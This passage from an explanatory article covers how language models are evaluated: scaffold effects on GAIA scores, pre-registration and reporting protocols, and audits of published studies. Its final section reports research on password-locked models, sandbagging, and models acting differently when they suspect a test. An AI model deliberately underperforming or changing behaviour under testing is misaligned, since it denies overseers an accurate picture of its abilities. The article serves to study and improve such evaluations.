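The headline result is that Opus answered 84% of the harder questions correctly with the team of roles and 56% with ReAct, a gap of 28 percentage points. These figures exclude attempts that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If crashed attempts count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The true gap may be between these two figures. The fault mainly affected the team and plan-first scaffolds, so counting crashes as wrong answers is unfair to them. But excluding crashes could favour them, because the fault arose when the model fetched web pages, and questions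 that need more pages may be harder.

The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the scaffold and the tools together, and that only comparing the other two with each other isolates the effect of the scaffold. For Opus, those two had nearly the same estimated advantage over ReAct, so the tools could account for much of it. For Gemini, the plan-first scaffold scored 86% on the harder questions and the team scaffold scored 75%. None of Gemini's attempts crashed, so this 11-point difference is the better evidence that a scaffold's structure matters.

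Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. With the crashed attempts left out, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for the three Claude models was:

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held for the easier questions and failed for the harder ones. The scaffolds also affected the five models differently (p < 0.0001), which is the interaction in the equation above. So giving every model the same scaffold doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the scaffold may suit one of them better. Starace turned reasoning off for all five models, mainly to limit costs, so the gaps might differ in ordinary use.

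Unequal effort is a problem in well-known evaluations too. Starace notes that METR, which estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others. Rankings may be more reliable than scores, though. Starace cites a 2026 study of 33 scaffolds by Ndzomga, in which changing the scaffold made models' exact scores harder to predict but left their order stable.

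### Registering the plan and reporting everything

An evaluator who runs 16 combinations and publishes the most striking one can mislead readers with accurate data. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol against this, modelled partly on clinical trials. It has six phases:

1. Define the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success.
2. Choose the tests and specify the analysis.
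3. Write a project plan and register it in a time-stamped repository.
4. Run a pilot, then collect the data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. Draw conclusions, and explain every departure from the plan in a final report.

The registration can stay private, and evaluators may revise earlier phases as long as they document the changes. Pre-registration doesn't prevent bad luck or faulty design. Starace pre-registered the GAIA study and still ended up with mismatched tools and only 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs completed. But because the plan was public, readers can see that the tools were meant to match and that reasoning was meant to be on.

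The UK institute's protocol serves a similar purpose within one organisation. Researchers following its checklist set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of the tuning. They report failures as well as successes, which also saves colleagues from repeating experiments that didn't work. The institute treats writing good prompts as a set of evolving norms, so this part of the protocol depends more on judgement.

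A full report on a test of strategic reasoning would include every prompt the testers tried, the model version and reasoning setting, the token limit, the raw answers, and the number of invalid answers. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could correct the bluffing benchmark only because the raw answers still existed.

Published studies often leave out basic settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. The September 2026 version covers 18,574 papers. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they examined give the date of testing, and only 21.2% of papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was on or off. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

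Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models were behind the best model available at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

That figure depends heavily on estimates, because most papers don't give test dates and Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess them. In the 746 scored papers that do give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who report dates may be more careful to test recent models, so the smaller figure may not apply to the rest. Because of the gap, a reader should treat "language models can't do this" as a statement about particular models and settings. The gap doesn't mean that a finding is wrong, as the audit points out, since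 nobody has repeated these tests on newer models.

Official guidance has grown during 2026, mostly for tests of capability. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on choosing, running and reporting such tests, and the international network's July advice builds on that draft. The network's advice does not cover tests of propensity, such as whether a model will collude, bluff or betray a partner.

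### Hidden abilities and awareness of the test

Even a well-designed search for the best prompt can miss an ability, and testers normally can't tell how often that happens. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper, measures this with models whose abilities are known. The researchers trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. They trained some of these models further to make the ability harder to recover.

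On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering their internal activity did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked for the harder kind. Combining techniques seemed to help. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it, but they can't for many commercial models. The earlier *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few good demonstrations were often enough, even when they covered only a narrow part of the task.

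When fine-tuning improves a model's strategic reasoning, the tester may have taught the ability rather than revealed it. In the password experiments, the researchers know the ability was already there, but they don't know this about an ordinary model. Training can teach such skills: Nie and colleagues' small model learned to solve unfamiliar matrices by training on other matrices. A tester can get some idea of which happened by giving the same demonstrations to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as quickly, the demonstrations are probably teaching the skill.

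These experiments also bear on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A sandbagging model's low score would be poor evidence that it lacked the ability. Success in eliciting abilities locked behind planted passwords offers limited reassurance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

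A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. This most directly weakens claims about propensity, because behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use. The problem is especially likely in game experiments, since few real users present a decision as a payoff matrix with actions called A and B. A tester can compare prompts that look like a test with more natural ones, and search the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested, as Cobben and colleagues did. The international network recommends reporting such remarks alongside the results, though their absence is only weak evidence that a model did not suspect a test.
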